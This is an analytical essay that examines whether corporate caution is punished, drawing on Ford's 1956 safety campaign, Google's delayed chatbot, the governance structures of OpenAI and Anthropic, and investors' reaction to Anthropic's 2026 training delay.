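The last two rows conflict on whether Ford narrowed Chevrolet's lead. They are based on different measures, and sales records from the period are unreliable, partly because each company accused the other of registering unsold cars. But none of the four rows shows Ford losing much overall market share. Ford sold 1,668,340 cars in 1956. If its sales had fallen by 26.6%, as the industry's did, it would have sold about 25,000 fewer.

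That comparison doesn't prove that the campaign helped, because nobody knows how many cars Ford would have sold if it had spent the same money advertising something else. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold 200,000 more cars than they expected in a bad year. They may have been right, but they were also defending their own campaign.

Chevrolet had other advantages that year. GM had restyled it and was offering 20 models, while Ford had hardly changed its cars. Chevrolet's V-8 engine, new in 1955, was winning buyers, and its advertising promoted its stock-car victories. Ford's marketing research office, in a report Gringhuis quotes, attributed the competition Ford faced to styling and the new engine. Chevrolet gained 2.8 points of market share, while GM's Buick, Oldsmobile and Pontiac divisions together lost 2.7. Market shares can't show which customers switched, but these figures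 give no reason to think that Chevrolet's new customers were mostly people Ford had frightened off.

Ford's report is not neutral evidence either, because the company had an obvious reason to show that its safety campaign had worked. The report dates from March 1966, when Congress was considering a car safety law and the industry was under attack for neglecting safety. Gringhuis was unconvinced, arguing that the only fair comparison for Ford was Chevrolet, because the two brands were similar in price and prestige, and that Ford had lost ground to Chevrolet.

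The orders for optional equipment are better evidence of what customers wanted. In the first year, 45% of Ford buyers ordered the padding. Ford said one buyer in seven ordered belts, though Ronan also gives a figure of 11.2%. By comparison, 6% of buyers had ordered tinted glass in its first year, 4% power steering and 25% an automatic transmission. The comparison somewhat favors the safety options, since a $16 pad is an easier purchase than a new transmission. Still, Ford could hardly conclude that its customers had no interest in safety when nearly half of them bought the padding.

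Short supply may have held down the figure for belts. McNamara told a congressional committee that demand had far exceeded Ford's expectations. Buckle makers were used to supplying about 50 a month, mostly for aircraft, and Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day, so dealers ran short. Promotion seems to have mattered too. According to Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first*, Chevrolet also offered belts and a padded dashboard in 1956 but did not promote them heavily. Ronan estimates that at most 5% to 7% of all new-car buyers that year bought belts, well below Ford's share. Ford's advertisements may have persuaded people to buy belts or attracted buyers who already wanted them.

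The survey evidence is harder to interpret. A month after the launch, nearly 60% of car owners understood what the safety package was for and associated it with Ford. At the Chicago car show, 31% of those who wanted to buy a Ford gave safety as their main reason. Among people who did buy one, 14% did. John Crawford, an advertising professor who visited a car show that year for an agency, told Gringhuis that he had watched visitors kick tires and admire the styling but heard little about safety until he reached the lobby. There, researchers in white coats were asking people what mattered most about the new cars. He suspected that visitors said "safety" because they thought they should. Surveys of Ford buyers also leave out people who decided against a Ford because the talk of crashes put them off.

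By the time Ford took the lead in 1957, it had dropped the safety advertising and regained its advantage in styling. Because Ford had changed both at once, it's impossible to tell from its recovery whether the safety campaign or the old styling had hurt sales.

The 1956 figures support a narrower lesson than the one the industry drew. Ford may have made a mistake by leading with safety in a year when its main rival had a better-looking car and a more exciting engine. Gringhuis called this "misplaced emphasis". Such a mistake would be a reason to change the advertisements, but it would not show that customers reject safety features, much less that a carmaker loses money by fitting them.

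### Why Ford gave up so quickly

Ford's management changed the advertising about four months into the model year, too early to know how the year would turn out. The official reason was weak sales. Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked the industry's safety record, attributed the change to pressure from GM. In his account, which Ronan relays, a GM executive telephoned Ford's vice-president of sales in December 1955 to object to the campaign, and others appealed to former GM managers who now worked at Ford. GM supposedly feared that Ford was making the public nervous about driving in general. Curbside Classic lists this among several theories without choosing between them.

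Nader was hostile to the carmakers, and a phone call would not prove that Ford gave in to it. But if he was even partly right, the industry misunderstood why Ford stopped advertising safety. Other carmakers knew that Ford had stopped, but without its surveys or its figures on options, they could only guess at the reasons. Each could then treat Ford's decision as evidence that customers had rejected safety, which is how an information cascade begins.

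At first, while Ford seemed to be gaining from its safety campaign, rivals began to copy it. GM, which had opposed seat belts and said it would not offer them, decided in late 1955 to sell them as an option. Chrysler planned to adopt Ford's five-part package a few months after Ford, and other companies gave safety more space in their advertising. Anthropic hopes its rivals in AI will respond to a careful company in much the same way. After Ford's reversal, Ronan writes, the industry's opposition to safety measures hardened.

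The equipment mostly worked, though less well than Ford had first claimed. Automotive History Review reports that by March 1957 the Cornell researchers had found 60% fewer injuries among people wearing the belts, but no statistically significant difference in the most dangerous injuries. In crashes without a rollover, the new latches cut the number of doors that came open by a third. The recessed steering wheel gave weak results, and a collapsing column later replaced it. Someone reviewing these results honestly in 1957 could have recommended keeping the latches and redesigning the wheel, but would have had no reason to conclude that customers did not care about safety.

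### From the slogan to the safety law of 1966

Ronan writes that Ford's reversal delayed action on car safety by almost a decade and, based on Ford's own estimates, caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. Ford believed that seat belts in every vehicle would cut annual deaths from 40,000 to 20,000, and the figure is that reduction over ten years.

This is far too high. It would be right only if everyone in the country had had a belt, and worn it, from 1956. Most cars on the road that year were older models, and only about one Ford buyer in seven ordered belts. If one car in seven had had belts and everyone inside had worn them, Ford's estimate implies about 2,900 lives saved a year, but only after many years of replacing old cars. A longer campaign would probably have persuaded more people, but nobody can say how many. GM, the strongest opponent of belts in 1955, made them standard on all its cars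 before 1966, so for some buyers the delay ended before the law required belts.

The effect on regulation is less clear still. Pressure for a law had started before Ford changed course. In November 1955 a Michigan doctor asked the American Medical Association to support federal safety standards, and by December a seat belt bill was before the Senate. To win over his colleagues, McNamara had warned them that the government would step in if the industry did not act. If his campaign had succeeded, Congress might have seen less need to intervene. Ronan blames Ford's reversal for the lost decade, but also thinks it may have helped bring about regulation.

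The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in September 1966, had more immediate causes. Automotive History Review credits magazine articles and Nader's book with helping to pass it. Gringhuis thinks GM tipped the balance by hiring a private detective to investigate Nader, which embarrassed the whole industry. The act required the government to set safety standards, starting with the 1968 models, according to the journalist Greg Daugherty. None of these accounts shows that the slogan delayed Congress by any particular number of years. More plausibly, the slogan helped carmakers justify doing little, and their inaction eventually strengthened the case for a law.

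Carmakers quickly dropped the slogan once politicians took an interest in safety. Ford promoted its 1966 models with a twelve-page section on safe driving in *Time* and called them the safest cars in its history. In July 1966 a car executive told the trade magazine *Printers' Ink*, "If it's safety they want, it's safety they'll get." Political attention had given the industry a new reason to offer safety, even though there was no sudden proof that customers would pay for it.

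The story of 1956 has been harder to correct. The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, says in its description of an advertisement in its collection, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, that selling safety did not increase sales. That is true, but sales fell across the industry. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, writes that "very few customers" took the padding and belts, while Curbside Classic reports that 20% of the cars had belts and blames the supplier for the low figure. Even Automotive History Review, a peer-reviewed journal, repeated in 2022 that safety "didn't sell". *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, is more careful. It finds little evidence that the campaign drove customers away and suggests that most paid no attention to it.

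### Google and the chatbot it held back

The case that caution hurt Google is much stronger than the case that it hurt Ford. Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, in 2017. In May 2021 the company demonstrated LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, but gave the public only limited access. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that two of the engineers behind LaMDA had pushed for a wider release and that executives had refused, partly because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 and founded their own chatbot company.

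OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it became popular within days. According to CNBC, Google employees asked at a staff meeting in December whether the company had missed an opportunity, and Jeff Dean, its head of AI, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up if its chatbot gave wrong answers. He presented caution as a sensible choice for a company that people trust for facts. Many outsiders took the same facts as evidence that Google had been too timid.

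Google quickly acted on the criticism. On 20 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept. The company also planned a faster route through its fairness and ethics reviews of AI products. It announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope. After Reuters pointed it out, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. Investors may have been reacting to a weak presentation as much as to the error, but haste had hurt Google's reputation, as Dean had feared.

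Caution was probably one cause of the delay. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Since Google could do this so quickly, it could presumably have released some kind of chatbot earlier. But early reviewers generally found Bard weaker than ChatGPT, which suggests that Google had not been holding back a finished rival.

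The company also had commercial reasons to wait. Search advertising brought in about $162 billion of Alphabet's $283 billion revenue in 2022, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives users less reason to click on an advertisement. A chatbot is also more expensive to run. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard search. An executive worried about revenue or costs could have supported a longer safety review without caring much about safety, and the delay would have looked the same to outsiders.

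Google's organisation was another possible cause. It had two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which worked largely apart and competed for computing power until the company merged them in April 2023. Poor product judgement may have mattered as well. Google's managers did not foresee how many people would want to talk to a chatbot, but neither did OpenAI's staff, who released ChatGPT as a "research preview". Several of them later told MIT Technology Review that its success surprised them, since models with similar abilities had been available to software developers for months without causing much excitement. Google's failure to pursue a market that even OpenAI did not expect is therefore weak evidence that Google's safety rules were too strict.

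Google regained its position. Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro set another in November 2025. Google's growing advertising revenue helped pay for the recovery.

Critics of Google's caution could say that the company recovered because it started taking more risk. The recovery is as hard to interpret as Ford's in 1957. Google had shortened its reviews, but it had also merged its laboratories, put its best researchers on a single family of models and spent heavily on computing power. Faster reviews might explain why Bard came out in March 2023 and not later that year. They can't easily explain why a Google model was better than its rivals two years later, because reviewing a finished model does little to change how capable it is.

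### What the two cases have in common

Ford and Google were cautious in different ways, and people drew different lessons from them. Ford added protection to its cars and asked customers to pay for some of it. The resulting slogan meant that people won't buy safety even for themselves. Google withheld a product, and people concluded that a company that waits will lose its market to one that doesn't. If an AI developer stalled, critics might say that its customers disliked the safeguards, that it released its models too late, or both, and evidence against one explanation wouldn't refute the other.

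Google's case is closer to the choices Anthropic faces, because a delayed model can lose customers to a rival even if everyone agrees that the delay made it safer. Ford's case is the better warning that publishing good data about a stall may not be enough to correct a wrong explanation of it. Ford had detailed figures on sales and options, and some came out in 1956 and 1957, while people were still making up their minds. Its own researchers later argued that the campaign had succeeded, but the industry kept the slogan.

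Both companies also acted before they had enough evidence to tell whether caution was to blame. Ford had about four months of sales when it changed its advertising, and Google had watched ChatGPT for seven weeks when the press reported the company's new attitude to risk. They didn't need to be sure of the cause to respond. It was reasonable for Ford to try new advertisements in a bad year and for Google to speed up a chatbot when a rival had one. The damage came from treating these responses as proof of what had caused the problem.

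Chrysler's experience with air bags suggests the opposite. In 1988 the company began making driver's air bags standard, and by the 1990 model year it fitted them to every car it built in the United States. It advertised them heavily. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had been selling Fords in 1956 and had long opposed air bags. When Chrysler lost nearly $800 million in 1991, commentators could have blamed safety again, but they mostly blamed the recession and the company's ageing designs. Air bags continued to spread through the industry.

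Chrysler had an important advantage over Ford. A federal rule was already forcing all carmakers to phase in either air bags or automatic seat belts, so its rivals had to spend money on protection too. Buyers had also had three decades to get used to the idea. The case shows that a company can promote safety and run into trouble without people concluding that safety was the cause, though it doesn't prove that safety sells.

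These cases can't show how often people blame caution for a setback. Ford and Google are on record because that explanation spread. A writer looking for examples would find a few whether people wrongly blame caution for one setback in two or one in fifty. When a careful company falls behind and everyone correctly blames its products, there is no slogan to look up. Chrysler doesn't help either, because it was included as a contrary example. Estimating the frequency would require a list of companies that took costly precautions, chosen without regard to how they fared, and a record of what people said about each one that later fell behind.

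## What investors did about safety governance at OpenAI and Anthropic

Ford's managers could drop their safety campaign within months because the decision was theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic each set up a body that could, on paper, put the company's mission ahead of profit even when managers or investors objected. Both then raised very large sums from people who had little control over that body. Investors who believed that caution was uncompetitive would probably demand that companies weaken such bodies, or pay less for shares in companies that kept them.

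### How OpenAI's board got its power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. By 2019 it needed far more money than donors were likely to give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its main duty to humanity, not to shareholders. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) reports that Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2023 and had no seat on the board. Venture capital firms such as Sequoia had no say either. OpenAI was open about this, and its legal documents advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

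### The five days of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and gave no details. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, found out a minute before the public did, according to Confino.

OpenAI's investors couldn't vote out its directors, as shareholders in most companies can. Several lobbied for Altman's return instead, and Reuters reported that some were considering a lawsuit. Microsoft had more leverage because OpenAI depended on its computing power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him, and said publicly that he wanted changes to OpenAI's governance.

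Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat credible. More than 700 of roughly 750 signed a letter saying they would leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Many were presumably loyal to him or afraid for the company, but they also had money at stake, because investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at around $86 billion. By 22 November Altman had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

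The board's stated reason for removing Altman was candour, but many people, with some reason, understood the crisis as a fight between safety and commerce. The New York Times reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, feared that Altman was bringing the technology to market too quickly. But Sutskever changed sides within days, and Emmett Shear, the board's choice for interim chief executive, wrote that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm blamed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

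The two explanations overlap. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Directors can't oversee safety if the chief executive misinforms them about it, so the dispute about candour may also have been about safety. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, responded to Toner by citing WilmerHale's findings.

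An investor who accepted the popular explanation might conclude that a board devoted to safety could wreck a valuable company at any time. The board's own account supports only the narrower conclusion that directors who fire a popular chief executive and won't explain why are likely to lose. The board had not delayed a model or ordered a costly safeguard in either account, so the crisis provided almost no evidence about the alignment tax.

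The crisis showed that the board was weaker than it had seemed. The directors had a legal right to dismiss Altman, but within five days employees and a supplier, who had no votes on the board, forced them to reinstate him. A calm investor could have been less worried about the nonprofit after the crisis than before it. The sale of employees' shares went ahead in early 2024 at close to the planned valuation.

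### Funding that depended on a new structure

Later investors still wanted the structure changed. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and the press reported that investors could ask for their money back if the company didn't become a for-profit within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but disclosed that the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

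OpenAI's first restructuring plan, announced in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The company dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. It completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

OpenAI's investors exchanged their capped stakes for ordinary shares in a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can block a model's release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. These safeguards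 are probably weaker in practice than on paper, because the Foundation's board and the company's board had nearly the same members at first.

SoftBank went ahead with its full investment although the nonprofit had kept control, which suggests that the cap on returns bothered investors more than the safety powers did. One possible reason is that the cap was certain to limit the returns on a very successful investment, while the safety powers would cost investors money only if somebody used them. After November 2023, investors may also have doubted that anyone would. The attorneys general did more than the investors to preserve the nonprofit's control, so the outcome is not evidence that investors wanted the nonprofit to keep it.

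### Anthropic's Trust and its share classes

After OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors wanted to know whether its own safety body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could cause a similar one. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, and its five trustees own no Anthropic stock. One of them is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). The trustees can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. According to NDTV Profit, they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they would have to appoint directors willing to do it. This makes a sudden dismissal less likely but doesn't rule one out.

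Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They have more freedom to refuse a high offer for the company than the directors of an ordinary corporation. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that, in Gadinis's view, its directors would have had a duty to accept even if they considered him the wrong owner.

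The founders' power is newer than the Trust's. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), from the law firm directory The Legal 500, points out that the first of the seven draft prospectuses Anthropic filed gave the founders no special share. A later draft gave them one that carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The final structure has five classes of stock.

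| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a joint company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
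| E | Other employees | Limited matters only | No |

A majority of the co-founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's. The arrangement has no fixed end date, but it ends if a supermajority of the co-founders gives up the share or, after a transition period, once fewer than three of them remain at the company.

### Whether the Trust could stop the company

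Anthropic describes the Class T directors as a majority of the board, but that majority depends on one seat that the Trust can't fill alone. Boston 25 News reports that the Trust elects three of the seven directors by itself and stockholders elect another three, with the founders holding most of those votes. The Trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

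Suppose the trustees want to stop the release of a model and the founders want to go ahead. If the directors vote the way the people who elected them want, they split three to three, and the seventh director decides. The Trust can't replace that director unless the founders' committee agrees. Directors may be more independent than this, and one chosen by the founders might well vote to stop a dangerous release, but the Trust can't be sure of winning the vote.

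The Irish Times quotes Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied Anthropic's structure, as saying that the recent changes "watered down" the Trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. Gadinis is more doubtful, pointing out that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board if they disagree with it. Mowshowitz goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. By his reading, the founders can overrule the Trust if employees support them, and the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

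Anthropic's defence is that the founders are guardians of the mission, "distinctly equipped" for the role, as it put it in a draft quoted by The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Anyone who trusts the founders on safety can see their vote as an extra protection, since no outside investor can force them to hurry, but it protects caution much less if the founders themselves want to hurry. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), found it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their commitment to safety.

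Shareholders have little chance of removing the Trust. When Anthropic created it, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent, and some observers worried that Amazon and Google might one day provide many of those votes. The two companies now own about 28% of the shares but hold Class N stock, which carries almost no votes. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO: Oversubscription proves appetite, not understanding* (2026), taking back the Trust's seats would require the votes of 85% of all Class A shares even after the founders' share is gone, so anyone with a little over 15% could block it.

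### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its risk section was about 94 pages long, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. An earlier confidential draft devoted about 80 of its 261 main pages, or 31%, to risks. The risk section of SpaceX's prospectus took up 14%, according to the page counts in Wang and Soni (2026), *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

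Anthropic disclosed that it had put off pretraining by more than a month, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. NDTV Profit reports that the company also warned that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value.

Anthropic was blunter in the confidential draft, writing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted by The Straits Times. Companies often ask shareholders to accept lower profits now in return for higher profits later, but by including the long term, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its caution might never pay for itself.

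It also gave investors reasons to expect the opposite. In the draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns uncertain, but said it believed that "the market will reward it". It described a steady stream of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Wang and Soni cited these statements alongside a figure Anthropic had published in September. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety. The figure leaves out delays and lost sales, so it doesn't measure the whole cost of caution, but an investor who saw it would have little reason to expect safety research to use up the company's budget.

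Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He also notes that the company does not plan to slow down on its own, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI.

Warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of what a company will do. Lawyers include every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one the company knew about and left out. A company can write "We might delay a model" without ever delaying one. The delay to pretraining is stronger evidence, because Anthropic said it had already happened. Anyone who read that far knew before buying that the company had put off its most important project for security reasons.

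### The offering

Anthropic sold its shares on 18 November at $83 each, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, but buyers took 980 million and paid $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. About $79.4 billion of that went to Anthropic and the rest to existing stockholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). A private sale to technology companies brought in another $26 billion, and the banks that ran the offering used their option to buy $12.2 billion more, bringing the total to about $120 billion.

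Investors had ordered six or seven times as many shares as were available, according to estimates in Financial Express' *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO*. The first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Within days the shares had fallen below $83, but they rose on 30 November, when Amodei publicly described the training delay.

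The demand for Anthropic's shares is weaker evidence of investors' views on the Trust than it appears. Anthropic offered only about 6% of the company, and some investors who expected large allocations were already reselling parts of them at a premium of 3% to 5%. Index funds, which buy whatever is in their index, may buy as much as 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. These buyers did not need to form an opinion about the Trust. The Irish Times quotes Paul Abrahimzadeh of the investment firm 1789 Capital: "You have to own it. The question is at what price?"

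### Whether investors accepted the governance, discounted it or ignored it

The best direct evidence of investors' thinking comes from Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic. Investment managers called him repeatedly in the months before the offering to ask about the company's strategy. He told the New York Times, whose article The Irish Times reprinted, that few of their questions were about governance. Underwood believed that Anthropic would sometimes choose safety over money, and thought this might deter some investors. He is only one person, and the callers may have considered a lawyer a better source on governance. Still, people who expected the Trust to cost them a lot would probably have asked a former insider about it.

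Some professionals asked for a discount. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for valuing companies, called the voting structure "deviously self-serving" and wanted a "much larger discount" for it, according to The Business Times. He valued Anthropic at close to $1.48 trillion. The price of $83 a share implied a value of roughly $1.1 trillion counting only shares already issued, or about $1.5 trillion including those the company may eventually have to issue, for instance to employees. Buyers therefore got a discount from his estimate only if it had covered just the issued shares.

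The data company PitchBook (2026) had also been uncertain. Before the public prospectus came out, it scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and said the prospectus could lower the score as far as 5.5 or raise it as far as 8.5, the widest range for anything it rated. But among other things, it was waiting to learn whether the Amodeis would get founder control, which is not a safety measure.

Most of the recorded complaints are also about the founders. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, said it would "wait and see" how the structure works, and objected that the founders are "ultimately" accountable to themselves. It had raised similar concerns about Musk's control of SpaceX, and investors have long complained about Mark Zuckerberg's voting power at Meta, though neither company sells itself on safety. If Anthropic's shares did trade at a discount for governance,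 much of it may have been the discount investors ordinarily apply to founder-controlled companies.

Anthropic's valuation fell before the offering, but the drop is hard to blame on either the founders or the Trust. The company was reportedly considering about $2 trillion in early October, then lowered its target to about $1.5 trillion by the time it began meeting investors. Reuters had described the founders' share and the safety warnings in late September, before the target fell. Between early October and the investor meetings, Anthropic reported much slower third-quarter growth, and technology shares fell. Anthropic also disclosed the training delay, which could have contributed.

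Even a real discount for safety might be too small to detect in the share price. Suppose investors thought there was a one in ten chance that the Trust would one day force a decision that cost shareholders a fifth of the company's value. They should then pay 2% less for the shares (0.1 × 20%), or about $30 billion on a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but the shares moved by 34% before most people could buy one. Investors would apply no discount if they thought the Trust would never act, or if they thought its caution would earn shareholders as much as it cost them, and nobody could tell from the price which they believed.

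Investors seem to have accepted the safety governance because they didn't expect it to cost them much. Some may have agreed with Anthropic that safety is good for business, but the lack of questions suggests that more of them considered it unimportant. It has not cost them much so far. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press that "the real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Investors also have little history to guide them, since Anthropic was worth about 30 times as much as the next-largest listed public benefit corporation, the software company Veeva Systems.

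### Investors without votes still have money

OpenAI's investors got what they wanted in 2025 because the company needed their next payment. Anthropic's shareholders lack that leverage at present because the company has around $250 billion available. A Financial Times analysis, summarised in Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?*, suggested that a weak share price might not change its managers' priorities either.

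Anthropic has agreed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power, with about $70 billion due within a year. It must pay for much of this whether or not it has the customers to use it. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February that if growth was half the expected rate, or came a year late, "you go bankrupt". He has since said that Anthropic hopes to borrow. Lenders don't get votes, but The Business Times points out that they can negotiate reporting duties and even vetoes that ordinary shareholders don't get.

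While Anthropic is growing, it can ignore a shareholder who thinks it is too careful. If its growth stalled, it would probably need new money just as its revenue fell short of its commitments, and whoever provided the money could ask for changes to its governance in return, as OpenAI's investors did. The founders could use their 50.1% to refuse the changes, but the funders could then withhold the money.

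## How capital responds to a delay and to a lag

On Monday 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was putting off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. This was the stock market's first chance to react to a costly precaution at the company, and the shares rose 15.9% that day, from $91.88 to $106.45. That added about $190 billion to Anthropic's market value, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on the German investor site AktienCheck. The rise doesn't show that investors reward caution, because too much else happened that day to say how much of it, if any, was a response to the delay.

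### How an event study works

Economists use an *event study* to estimate how a piece of news changed a share's price. Shares tend to rise and fall together, so the analyst first works out how far the share would normally have moved, given what the market did. The rest is the *abnormal return*:

$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

Here $R$ is the share's return on the day of the news and $R_m$ is the market's return. $\beta$ measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and $\alpha$ is its average return when the market stays flat. Suppose a share with an $\alpha$ of zero and a $\beta$ of 1.5 rises 5% on a day when the market rises 2%. Its normal return would be 3%, so its abnormal return is 2%. The news probably mattered if the share's unexplained movements on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 1%, but a 2% abnormal return is not unusual if the standard deviation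 is 4%.

The analyst estimates all of this from trading before the event. Craig MacKinlay's survey *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997) gives 120 trading days as an example. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days, which yields five close-to-close returns, and the first days after a record offering are not ordinary trading. The abnormal return depends heavily on the missing $\beta$. If AI shares in general had risen 3% on 30 November, Anthropic's abnormal return would be 12.9% with a $\beta$ of 1 and 6.9% with a $\beta$ of 3.

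An analyst could use the $\beta$ of similar companies. But the method also requires that the event was news to investors and that nothing else important happened at the same time.

### What else moved the shares

The delay was already in Anthropic's October prospectus, so investors could have allowed for it before they bought. They first learned of the new schedule, the 14-day waiting period and Amodei's proposals for a law on 30 November.

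*Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another AktienCheck article, reports that the shares joined the MSCI Global Standard Index at the close that day. Funds that track the index had to buy them whatever their managers thought of the delay. About 377 million shares changed hands, more than a third of the number sold in the main offering. Many existing shareholders could not sell until 15 December, when up to 303 million more shares become tradable. Forced purchases move the price further when there are fewer potential sellers.

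Traders had also heard rumours that Anthropic was about to publish research on encryption and that its November revenue had beaten expectations. An analyst at GF Securities had predicted further strong growth.

The shares were also already recovering. They had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, but by the close on 27 November they were 24% above that low. CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává* describes the month as the Nasdaq index's worst November since 2008.

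| Date | Closing price | Change | Reported news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November | about $83 | – | Shares reach their low of $73.85 |
| 27 November | $91.88 | about +10.7% | – |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | Training delay, MSCI entry, rumours |
| 1 December | about $110.80 | +4.1% | – |
| 2 December | about $111.80 | +0.9% | US intelligence agency urges faster change of encryption |
| 3 December | $121.04 | +8.3% | Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, back the change |
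| 4 December | $126.00 | +4.1% | OpenAI reportedly misses its revenue target |

The first two rows rely on finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026), whose figure for five sessions implies a close of about $83 on 25 November. The shares therefore gained more than 10% in the session before the announcement. A second article on the same site, *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026), links the recovery to Jensen Huang's return as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which lifted many AI shares. But it dates his return to 23 November, two days before Anthropic's low, so his return can explain only part of the recovery.

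A six-week delay would be hard to detect in these prices in any case. If all of Anthropic's future profits arrived six weeks later and investors discounted future money at 12% a year, the shares would be worth about 1.3% less, ignoring any customers lost to rivals. The daily changes in the table have a standard deviation of about 5%, so an analyst would have to average $(1.96 \times 5/1.3)^2 \approx 57$ similar announcements to distinguish a 1.3% effect from zero at the 95% level. At an established technology company with unexplained movements of 2%, about nine would be enough.

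The rise counts against the fear that investors would abandon Anthropic as soon as it put safety ahead of its schedule. If the announcement alone had lowered the price by 5%, everything else would have had to raise it by 22%. But the day's other gains could easily have hidden a loss of 1% or 2%. Investors may also have welcomed the delay. *Anthropic-Aktie* suggests that a company that puts safety before speed may be in a better position with regulators, but adds that this is an interpretation and that outsiders can't tell which factor was decisive.

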